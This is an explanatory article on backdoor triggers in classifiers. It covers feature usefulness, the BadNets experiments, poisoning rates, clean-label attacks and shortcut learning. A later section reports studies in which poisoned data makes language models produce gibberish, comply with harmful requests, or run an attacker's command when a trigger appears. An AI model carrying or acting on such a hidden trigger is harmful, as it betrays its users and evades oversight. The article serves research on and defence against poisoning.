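# Backdoor triggers and the difference between predictive and meaningful features

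## What it means for a feature to be useful

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in part of an image classifier's training data so that the trained classifier outputs a label the attacker chose whenever the pattern appears. Most research treats triggers as a security threat, but they also show that a feature can predict a label almost perfectly while having nothing to do with what is in the picture.

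Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, illustrate the attack with a red square. An attacker pastes the square onto a small fraction of the training pictures and labels those pictures "dog". A classifier trained on the result still recognises an ordinary photograph of a horse, but labels the same photograph "dog" when the square is added. No person would count a red square as evidence of a dog, but it was very good evidence in the training data because the pictures with the square were labelled "dog".

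In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) use cases like this one to question whether success at classification shows that a feature is "truly useful" in the way that the features people rely on are, since a meaningless pattern can also produce the desired classification. How widely this doubt applies depends on what "useful" means. The field has an exact definition, which requires some background on how classifiers learn.

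### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning, its developers start with a training set of inputs paired with correct labels. They also choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the classifier's answers are from the correct labels. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

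A low loss on the training set could come from memorising it, so before training, developers split their data at random and hold one part back as a test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a random split makes the two parts samples from the same distribution, meaning the same source of pictures and labels in the same proportions. A high test score shows that the classifier has picked up patterns that hold throughout that source, but not which patterns they are.

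This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture should matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise with a simple model. There are two labels, y = +1 (say, "dog") and y = −1 ("not dog"). The classifier computes several features f(x) of the input x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. The simplest loss is minus the average of y times that total. Raising the weight on one feature by one unit lowers the loss by exactly the average of y·f(x), the feature's correlation with the label. This calculation is the same whether the feature detects ears or red squares. The model leaves out the fact that real networks learn some features more easily than others.

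### Usefulness as a number

In this literature, a feature is any function of the input that a classifier could use, whether or not a person would have a name for it. Khaddaj and colleagues use features that take only the values 0 and 1, such as "contains cat ears". Under their definition, every trigger also has a corresponding feature, which outputs 1 when the trigger is present. Ilyas and colleagues allow any real number, so a feature can also measure how furry an animal looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that multiplying a feature by a large number doesn't make it look more useful.

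With that scaling in place, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. Suppose that half of a collection of 100 pictures show dogs, and let f be +1 for pictures with floppy ears and −1 for the rest. Floppy ears appear in 40 of the 50 dog pictures and in 10 of the 50 others. The product y·f is then +1 for 80 pictures and −1 for 20, and its average is 0.6. Someone who guessed from the ears alone would be right 80% of the time.

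Suppose 1% of the training pictures contain the red square, all of them labeled "dog", and "dog" makes up half of all labels. After scaling, the square feature has a value of about 9.95 where the square is present and −0.10 where it is absent, and its usefulness is only about 0.10. Its usefulness is low even though the square always predicts the label correctly, because the definition averages over all the pictures and 99% of them don't have the square.

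The square can have a strong effect on the pictures that contain it, even though its average usefulness is low. Suppose the simple model starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which sets each weight in proportion to the feature's usefulness. On a horse without floppy ears, the ears contribute 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 to the total. Adding a red square to the same picture contributes 0.10 × 9.95, or about +1.0, which changes the answer to "dog". On a picture without the square, the square feature contributes only about −0.01, which rarely changes the answer. A deep network is far more complicated, but this example shows how a classifier can behave normally on ordinary pictures and still call a horse a dog when the square is present.

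Because E is an average over a distribution, a feature's usefulness depends on the distribution. In a set of pictures without any squares, the square feature has the same value everywhere and its usefulness is zero. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a dataset of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the training set, a small patch sits in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones; in the test set, it sits on half of each. If the two groups are equally large, the feature "has no patch" has a usefulness of 0.9 for the label "high digit" in training and 0 in the test, because the same patch is no longer related to the labels.

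### Triggers and how to measure them

The target label is the one the attacker wants, "dog" in the opening case. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formally distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary edit by requiring that adding the trigger leave the true label unchanged. A horse with a red square on it is still a horse, but if an edit turned the horse into a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that, in practice, the trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would harm the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

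An attacker thus has two goals, which researchers measure separately. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns the target label. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) counts only inputs whose true label differs from the target. This exclusion matters because, if the target label is "dog" and the trigger is a red square, a model that labels a dog with a red square "dog" may be responding to the dog rather than the square.

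A model with no backdoor can still have an attack success rate above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports this baseline for two pairs of classes, using models trained on entirely clean labels. Such a model misclassified 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer, but 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be a sign of tampering for trucks and deer, but not for dogs and cats. Successful attacks reach rates far above either baseline while barely changing clean accuracy, so the usual test on held-out clean data doesn't detect them.

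### Shortcuts

Backdoor triggers are planted deliberately, but networks also learn similar shortcuts by accident. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

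At least three rules fit those training pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on a test set from the same distribution, however large. Geirhos and colleagues had to change the data to find out which rule the network used. The same problem arises with a classifier that labels cows correctly on grass but misses them on a beach.

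Calling a rule a shortcut involves a judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation. Its example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by looking at the background. The background is irrelevant if the purpose is to identify the kind of bird, but if the purpose is to classify birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are not. The training pictures could be the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the pictures and labels alone which features are relevant.

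Steinmann and colleagues list data poisoning as one way to introduce spurious correlations on purpose. A planted trigger is convenient to study because it is clearly irrelevant to the label and the experimenter knows exactly which pictures contain it. It is harder to decide whether grass or water in the background is relevant, and to know which pictures contain it.

### Usefulness under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker takes a trained model and searches for a change that pushes it towards a wrong answer. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data first and then add the trigger to an input.

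To describe features that small alterations can overturn, Ilyas and colleagues add an attacker to their definition. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

E[inf y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is an alteration from some permitted set, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small fixed amount, and "inf" selects the most damaging alteration for each input. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with alterations of size 0.1. If such an alteration can shift the feature's value by at most 0.1, the attacker can lower its usefulness for the label "cat" only from 1 to 0.9. But if a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its usefulness under attack is −0.2, so on average it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust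 if it is useful on unaltered data but not under attack.

Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, for linear features (weighted sums of pixel values), robust usefulness is ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest shift an attacker can cause in the feature, measured in units of the feature's normal variation from picture to picture. A feature that varies little across natural pictures is therefore fragile even if it tracks the label well. Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features, which is that a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can qualify even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this flaw but argued that their experiments rule out such blends as an explanation of their results.

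The usual defence, adversarial training, finds damaging alterations during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. It helps, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, correctly labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model correctly labelled 99.5% of unaltered pictures.

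A feature can be robustly useful without being meaningful, even though human perception is also robust to invisible changes. The red square is an example. An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot add or erase a bright red square, and so cannot fool a detector that responds only to a full-strength square.

Experiments with people also separate the two ideas. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, which follows from the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models could match any given person on each image. Another 17 robust models, not used to make the images,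 agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be narrower on everyday photographs, since these images were built to be divisive, but robust training had not given these models human category boundaries.

### Learning without labels

So far, we have measured features against labels, and the red square is useful only because of labels that an attacker chose. Some training methods use no human labels. In self-supervised learning, the task comes from the inputs. For example, developers might hide patches of a picture and train a network to reconstruct them from the rest. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and a good representation captures a lot about the picture's content.

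Such a network does not output labels like "dog", so researchers usually judge what it has learned with a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed its representation into a single linear layer, and train only that layer on labelled pictures. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), the layer sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. The layer can only take weighted sums, so a high score means that the representation already contained the information in an easily readable form. The probes in *DINOv3* (2025) recovered object categories and relative depth from the frozen outputs of a self-supervised model. Li and colleagues use linear probes to compare features across training methods. They reason that a feature that helps only when training includes labels may be more like a trigger, such as a red square, than a meaningful feature, such as an ear.

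## How a planted trigger comes to predict the target label

The red-square attack is dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker gives the altered pictures false labels. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, contrast this with clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct and manipulates the network's internal representation. They define the poisoning rate as the share of the training set that the attacker alters.

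### From a changed label to a learned rule

Suppose a classifier already recognises horses, and its next training picture shows a horse with a red square and is labelled "dog". The classifier predicts "horse", so the loss on this picture is high, and training changes the weights to make "dog" more likely.

Several changes to the weights would make the model more likely to label the altered horse picture "dog". One would make all horses look more like dogs to the model, but this would raise the loss on thousands of ordinary horse pictures. Another would link "dog" to an accidental detail of this one photograph, such as the shape of a cloud, but this wouldn't help with the altered pictures of cats and trucks. Linking the square to "dog" lowers the loss on every altered picture and barely affects the loss on ordinary pictures, because none of them contains the square. The small adjustments from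 all the altered pictures therefore add up to strengthen this link, while the ordinary horse pictures counteract adjustments to horses in general.

The classifier learns to answer "dog" if the square is present and otherwise to judge by the rest of the picture. This rule reproduces every label in the altered training set. Training relies on the recorded labels, so a false label changes the weights just as a correct one would.

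### The BadNets experiments

It was not obvious that an ordinary network could learn both parts of such a rule. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, first describes the task as a job for two networks, one to recognise the object and one to look for the trigger, with a final layer to choose between their answers. But in the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network of a fixed design, so the attacker cannot add a second network. The customer also tests the finished network on private pictures and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A single standard network therefore has to do both jobs without getting noticeably worse at recognising objects.

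Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which their ordinary network was 99.5% accurate. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original pictures. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the networks predicted the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time, despite the digit's shape.

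In another version, the trigger raised every digit's label by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was labeled 4. The network again learned the rule, with an average error of 0.56% on triggered digits and 0.48% on clean ones, against 0.50% for the ordinary network on clean digits. The altered training pictures carried all ten labels in roughly equal numbers, so the feature "has the trigger" has almost no correlation with any label, and its usefulness is close to zero, even though the trigger changes nearly every answer. The useful features are combinations, such as "has the trigger and looks like a 3", which predicts the label 4.

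The second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The main trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network was 89.3% accurate on clean pictures, against 90.0% for the ordinary network. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. That rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

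The averages don't show some of the damage. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem, but would not have learned that a yellow square was involved.

The sticker makes the signs somewhat harder to read, but nearly all of the failure comes from what the backdoored network learned in training. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, and it labelled only 1.3% of the triggered signs correctly. The ordinary network still labelled 82.0% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 90.0% of clean ones.

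The effect carried over to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from an American one without the backdoor. The Swedish training data contained no triggers, but retraining had kept the earlier layers, which still responded to the yellow square.

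### A worked example

A larger example with round numbers shows in what sense a trigger "predicts" a label. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, divided equally among its ten classes, which can be numbered 0 to 9. An attacker picks 500 training pictures at random, adds a red square to each and labels them all "class 0". About 50 of them belonged to class 0 already, so about 450 now have a false label. The altered training set looks like this:

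| | Labelled class 0 | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Without the square | 4,950 | 44,550 | 49,500 |

The probability of the label "class 0" is 1 for images with the square and 0.10 for images without it. If horses are not class 0, the contrast is greater among horses, because all of the 50 or so with a square have the label "class 0" and none of the other 4,950 do.

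The square's usefulness, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, is nevertheless small. Let y be +1 for pictures labelled class 0 and −1 for all others. The average of y is 1 among pictures with the square and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 among pictures without it. For a feature that is either present or absent, usefulness works out as the difference between these two averages multiplied by √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of pictures that have the feature. Here p is 0.01, so

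ρ = √(0.01 × 0.99) × (1 − (−0.8)) ≈ 0.0995 × 1.8 ≈ 0.18.

A perfect detector of pictures that truly show class 0 would have a usefulness of about 0.59 on the same data. The square scores much lower because it is rare, like the one in the "dog" example. If half of the training pictures had the square and the two probabilities stayed the same, its usefulness would be 0.9, although it would be no more reliable on any given picture.

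Now suppose the attacker adds the square to all 10,000 test pictures. Because every picture has the same square, the square can't help tell one class from another. The probability that a test picture with the square truly belongs to class 0 is 0.10, the same as for any test picture picked at random. In the training set, every picture with the square was labeled class 0.

A model that always follows the square labels all 10,000 pictures "class 0". It is 100% accurate against the attacker's labels but only 10% accurate against the true labels, because 1,000 of the pictures belong to class 0. Even those 1,000 answers are right by coincidence, since the square carries no information about a picture's true class.

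Researchers therefore have to say which labels they are scoring against. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports the attack success rate separately from the share of triggered pictures that get their original label. The two figures can't add up to more than 100%, because a model gives each picture only one label. In the worked example, if we leave out the pictures that truly belong to class 0, the attack success rate is 100% and the accuracy by the original labels is zero.

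Measurements on real networks come close to this arithmetic. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with the BadNets method labelled 81.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 10.1% of triggered ones. An unpoisoned model scored 81.4% on clean pictures and 77.8% on triggered ones, so the trigger itself hid very little of the picture. These are the attacker's best results from 50 training runs, so they don't represent a typical run.

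### Why a clean test set cannot reveal the trigger

One classifier might always judge by the object, while another does the same except when it detects a red square. If no test picture contains a red square, the two give identical answers and get the same score, however large the test set is.

Ordinary shortcuts escape notice when the misleading feature agrees with the correct answer throughout the test, as position did in the experiment with stars and moons by Geirhos and colleagues. A backdoor goes unnoticed because the test pictures don't contain its trigger.

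Test accuracy is also misleading if the attacker poisons the data before the developer splits it into training and test sets. About 100 of 10,000 test pictures would then contain the square, and about 90 of those would have false labels. The backdoored classifier would match the false labels and a clean one would not, so the backdoored classifier would score about 0.9 percentage points higher.

In recent experiments, learning a trigger usually reduces a model's accuracy on clean inputs very little, so a clean test is unlikely to expose the backdoor indirectly through lower accuracy. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports an average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91.59% for ten models with a small patch trigger and 91.61% for ten clean models. On a German traffic-sign dataset, the averages were 95.06% and 95.27%.

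Language models show the same pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a small language model tuned as a classifier. Its clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% as the number of poisoned examples rose to 50, by which point the backdoor worked essentially every time. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned and unpoisoned language models on five standard tests of general ability. For their largest models, the average score was 58.5% with poisoning and 58.3% without.

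In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed mathematically how poisoning affects a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two equally large groups of points. Poisoning shifts the neuron's decision boundary slightly, but accuracy rises on one group by about as much as it falls on the other. The remaining effect on clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate, so cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the effect about a hundred times smaller.

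*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a poisoned linear model can give exactly the same output as a clean one on all ordinary data. This happens when the ordinary data have no component in the direction that the trigger uses. For example, if a pixel in the dark corner of the MNIST images is zero in every clean image, a linear model multiplies that pixel's weight by zero, so the attacker can make the weight as large as they like without changing any clean answer.

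### How few examples are enough

Gu and colleagues reported that their attack on digits still worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. Later experiments needed far fewer. *Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that an attack using a small patch succeeded 99.92% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned. That is 50 pictures out of 50,000, a tenth of the 500 in the worked example. On the traffic signs, the same rate is about 39 pictures, and the attack succeeded 97.90% of the time. On a set of small photographs in 40 classes, it succeeded 95.69% of the time with 1% poisoned.

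These poisoning rates depend on how conspicuous the trigger is. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, a slight change to a single pixel needed a rate of 0.5% to succeed 91.28% of the time, and a faint, partly transparent patch needed 5% to succeed 96.86% of the time. The researchers looked for the lowest rate that succeeded roughly 90% of the time, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to common practice.

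Networks also respond to the trigger in pictures from classes that had no poisoned examples. In one version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, all the poisoned pictures came from a single class, but the trained networks gave the target label to 54.27% of triggered pictures from the other classes.

Poisoning more of the training data usually makes an attack stronger, but not always after a developer tries to repair the model. Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defence, the attacks mostly succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. After the models were briefly retrained on a small set of clean pictures, attacks were often most successful at intermediate rates. Their explanation is that the most heavily poisoned models had learned the clean pictures less well, so retraining changed them more and disrupted the backdoor.

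Theory supports the idea that very few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a trigger. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear neuron with one that can also learn a new feature, the squared response to the trigger. If the poisoned share is π and the strength of the trigger is α, poisoning shifts the linear neuron's weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance α in the same direction, so the push towards the target label is proportional to πα². In the neuron that learns the squared feature, the push is proportional to πα⁴. If an attacker uses 10,000 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must therefore be 100 times stronger to have the same effect on the linear neuron, but only ten times stronger for the feature-learning neuron. In simulations based on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same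 trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that even one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, both in linear models and in a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know some general facts about the training data, such as the number of examples and how large their values can get, but not the individual examples. The proof relies on making the poisoned example strong enough to outweigh the combined influence of the others, and the required strength grows with the size of the training set. Such an example might be easy to spot. The researchers don't examine that possibility, but in their tests on real datasets, much weaker examples than the proof requires were enough.

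The largest experiments on how many poisoned examples an attack needs have used language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. An attacker usually wants the trigger to make these models behave in a certain way rather than predict a label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, aiming to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

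Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The number also mattered far more than the share in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. For one model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as a possible mechanism, but it explains only part of this result. If the trigger stays the same, their formulas still require a fixed share of poisoned data, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the dataset.

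Other fine-tuning experiments also produced trigger effects with few poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. These poisoned examples, about 90 of the 24,500 in the whole fine-tuning set, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The classifier in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* began to respond to its trigger measurably more often than chance with 15 poisoned examples, or 2.7% of its training data.

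Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, so their results don't show that a few hundred documents are enough to teach a language model every behaviour. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages. Hu and colleagues tested this with a harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then trained the models further on clean data. With their more effective trigger, the model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights.

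They tried lower poisoning rates only with a less effective trigger. In a single training run at each rate, its success rate by the same measure fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of the text was poisoned to 1.4% when 0.0005% was. Even the lowest rate meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had reliably produced gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

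## Why networks learn the trigger so readily

In the opening example, the backdoored classifier labels the photograph "dog", even though only the red square favours that label and nearly everything else is evidence for "horse". A model small enough to work out by hand, with a single weight for the trigger, shows how ordinary training leads to this.

### One weight for the trigger

Suppose a classifier chooses between "dog" and "horse" by computing the score

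s = v + w·t.

Here v is the visible evidence, meaning everything in the picture except the square, and t is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "horse". If v = −8 for a typical horse picture, adding the square changes the answer only if w is greater than 8.

The usual loss for two labels converts the score s into a probability of "dog", p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and for a picture labelled "dog" the loss is −ln p. As w increases, this loss falls at the rate (1 − p)·t, so training on a poisoned picture raises w by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The table shows what happens for one poisoned horse picture as w grows.

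| w | Score | Probability of "dog" | Loss | Upward push on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The push stays near its maximum until w gets close to 8, and it fades only once the answer has changed.

The loss on clean pictures doesn't depend on w, because t is 0 for them and w drops out of the score. An ordinary horse has a loss of 0.0003 whether w is 0 or 12. Only a penalty on large weights, if the developer has added one, limits w.

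The visible evidence is much less free to change. The CIFAR-10 example has about 50 poisoned horses and 4,950 ordinary ones. If the model had no weight for the square, the two groups' opposing pushes on v would balance when the model gave every horse a 1% probability of the target label, a score of about −4.6. The model would still call every horse a horse, and the loss on the poisoned ones would stay at 4.6. A weight for the square reduces that loss to almost zero without changing the model's output for any other picture.

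### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* extends this reasoning from a single spare weight to any classifier with two labels, using a quantity called memorisation capacity. Some groups of inputs, such as horses with red squares, practically never appear in ordinary data. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of this kind that a model of the given type could label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

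The paper proves two theorems about this capacity, which here counts only groups that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. If the capacity is at least one, a backdoor attack exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the model type and on the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the paper's definition of success. Both theorems assume that the learner picks a rule with the fewest errors on the training set and that the correct classifier is among the rules it could pick.

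The always-dark corner pixel in MNIST gives a linear classifier a capacity of at least one, because the pixel's weight has no effect on ordinary pictures. More generally, if each input has d numbers but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity of a linear classifier is at least d − s. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k different triggers at once.

Now suppose each input is a pair of numbers, ordinary data fills a disc around the origin, and the classifier is a straight line through the origin. Any other line through the origin would mislabel a wedge of ordinary points, so the classifier cannot fit a second rule and the capacity is zero.

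Photographs are closer to the MNIST case because they use only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The paper also proves that a random direction will usually work as a trigger when a linear model has enough spare dimensions, even if the attacker knows nothing about the data. This may help explain why patterns as different as a single pixel and a picture of a flower have worked.

The zero-capacity theorem rules out only backdoors that don't reduce accuracy at all, and a real attacker might accept a small loss. The theorems also concern which rules fit the data, and a rule that fits could still be hard to learn through training.

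### How quickly training finds the trigger

Networks usually learn the trigger early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones in the first few passes through the training set. After two passes, it was close to zero for all but three attacks, one that lays a faint wave pattern over the picture and two that work on the network's internal representation. The loss on poisoned pictures tended to fall fastest for attacks with higher success rates.

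Their explanation is that a clean dataset always contains some hard pictures, while a trigger gives every poisoned picture the same easy cue. In the one-weight model, too, all poisoned pictures push the same weight in the same direction. Wu and colleagues measured these pushes in a real network. Poisoned pictures pushed the weights harder than clean ones did, and their pushes stayed aligned for longer. Once the network had learned a poisoned picture, it rarely got it wrong again.

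Wu and colleagues also found exceptions. In some runs with a small BadNets patch, the loss was no lower on poisoned training pictures than on clean ones, although the attack worked very well on test pictures. They suspect that random cropping during training sometimes cut off the patch, leaving a picture with a false label and no trigger to predict it from.

Another exception was a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the training set was poisoned, all 500 pictures that a defence singled out for their low early loss were poisoned, but at 5% none were. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% every picture in the target class had the trigger, while at 5% half of them did not. Networks therefore often learn the trigger quickly, but whether they do depends on what else they could use to predict the label.

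### Competition between features

Clean-label attacks show this dependence most clearly. Suppose the attacker adds the square to images of real dogs and keeps the label "dog". If the visible evidence already favours "dog" by 8, the push on w is 1 − p, or about 0.0003, which is some 3,000 times weaker than the push from a mislabelled horse. The square predicts the label perfectly, but it can barely reduce the loss, which is already low.

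This comparison assumes that the classifier can already recognise dogs. A network trained from scratch can detect neither dogs nor the trigger at first, and whichever it learns first reduces the training signal for learning the other.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white pattern in the corner. With false labels, about 75 poisoned pictures were enough for a very effective attack. With correct labels and otherwise unaltered pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in the target class poisoned.

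They then made the objects harder for a network to recognise, but kept the changes small enough that the labels still looked right to a person. One method blended each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which was more effective, used adversarial alterations computed on a separate model. It gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes with 75 correctly labelled pictures.

Turner and colleagues checked whether the network relied on the trigger by removing it from the poisoned training pictures and measuring the loss again. The loss stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed, whereas with the trigger it was as low as on clean pictures or lower. The network had fitted the poisoned pictures using the corner pattern and had not learned to recognise the objects in them, even though it recognised ordinary pictures well.

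A little random noise strengthened the attack, but enough noise to make the pictures unrecognisable made it ineffective. The one-weight model may explain why. If noise wipes out the visible evidence, v is close to 0 and a weight w of 4 is enough to bring the loss down to 0.018. That weight cannot overturn evidence of 8 in an ordinary picture. An adversarial alteration adds evidence for the wrong class, so w has to grow large enough to overcome it. Turner and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

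A trigger can also displace the features that normally identify a class. When all 5,000 pictures in the target class had the trigger, the network came to rely on it so completely that it misclassified every clean test picture from that class.

Another of their results fits the idea that a trigger adds to a score. They trained networks on a faint version of the pattern and tested them with the full-strength version. Wherever the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost every time. In the one-weight model, a stronger pattern is a larger t, so the same weight moves the score further.

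### Reliable features and easy features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that can give a feature an advantage over competing features. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Researchers trained networks on artificial datasets in which each example contained a "core" feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal by a constant. They then compared the networks with the statistically best classifier, which weighs the two features by the information they carry. When the features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough,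 they preferred the shortcut even though it was less reliable. For instance, they showed a clear bias towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal strength, and this bias was greater in deeper networks.

The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the researchers shrank the background in photographs of birds or removed its colour, the network became better at recognising birds against a misleading background.

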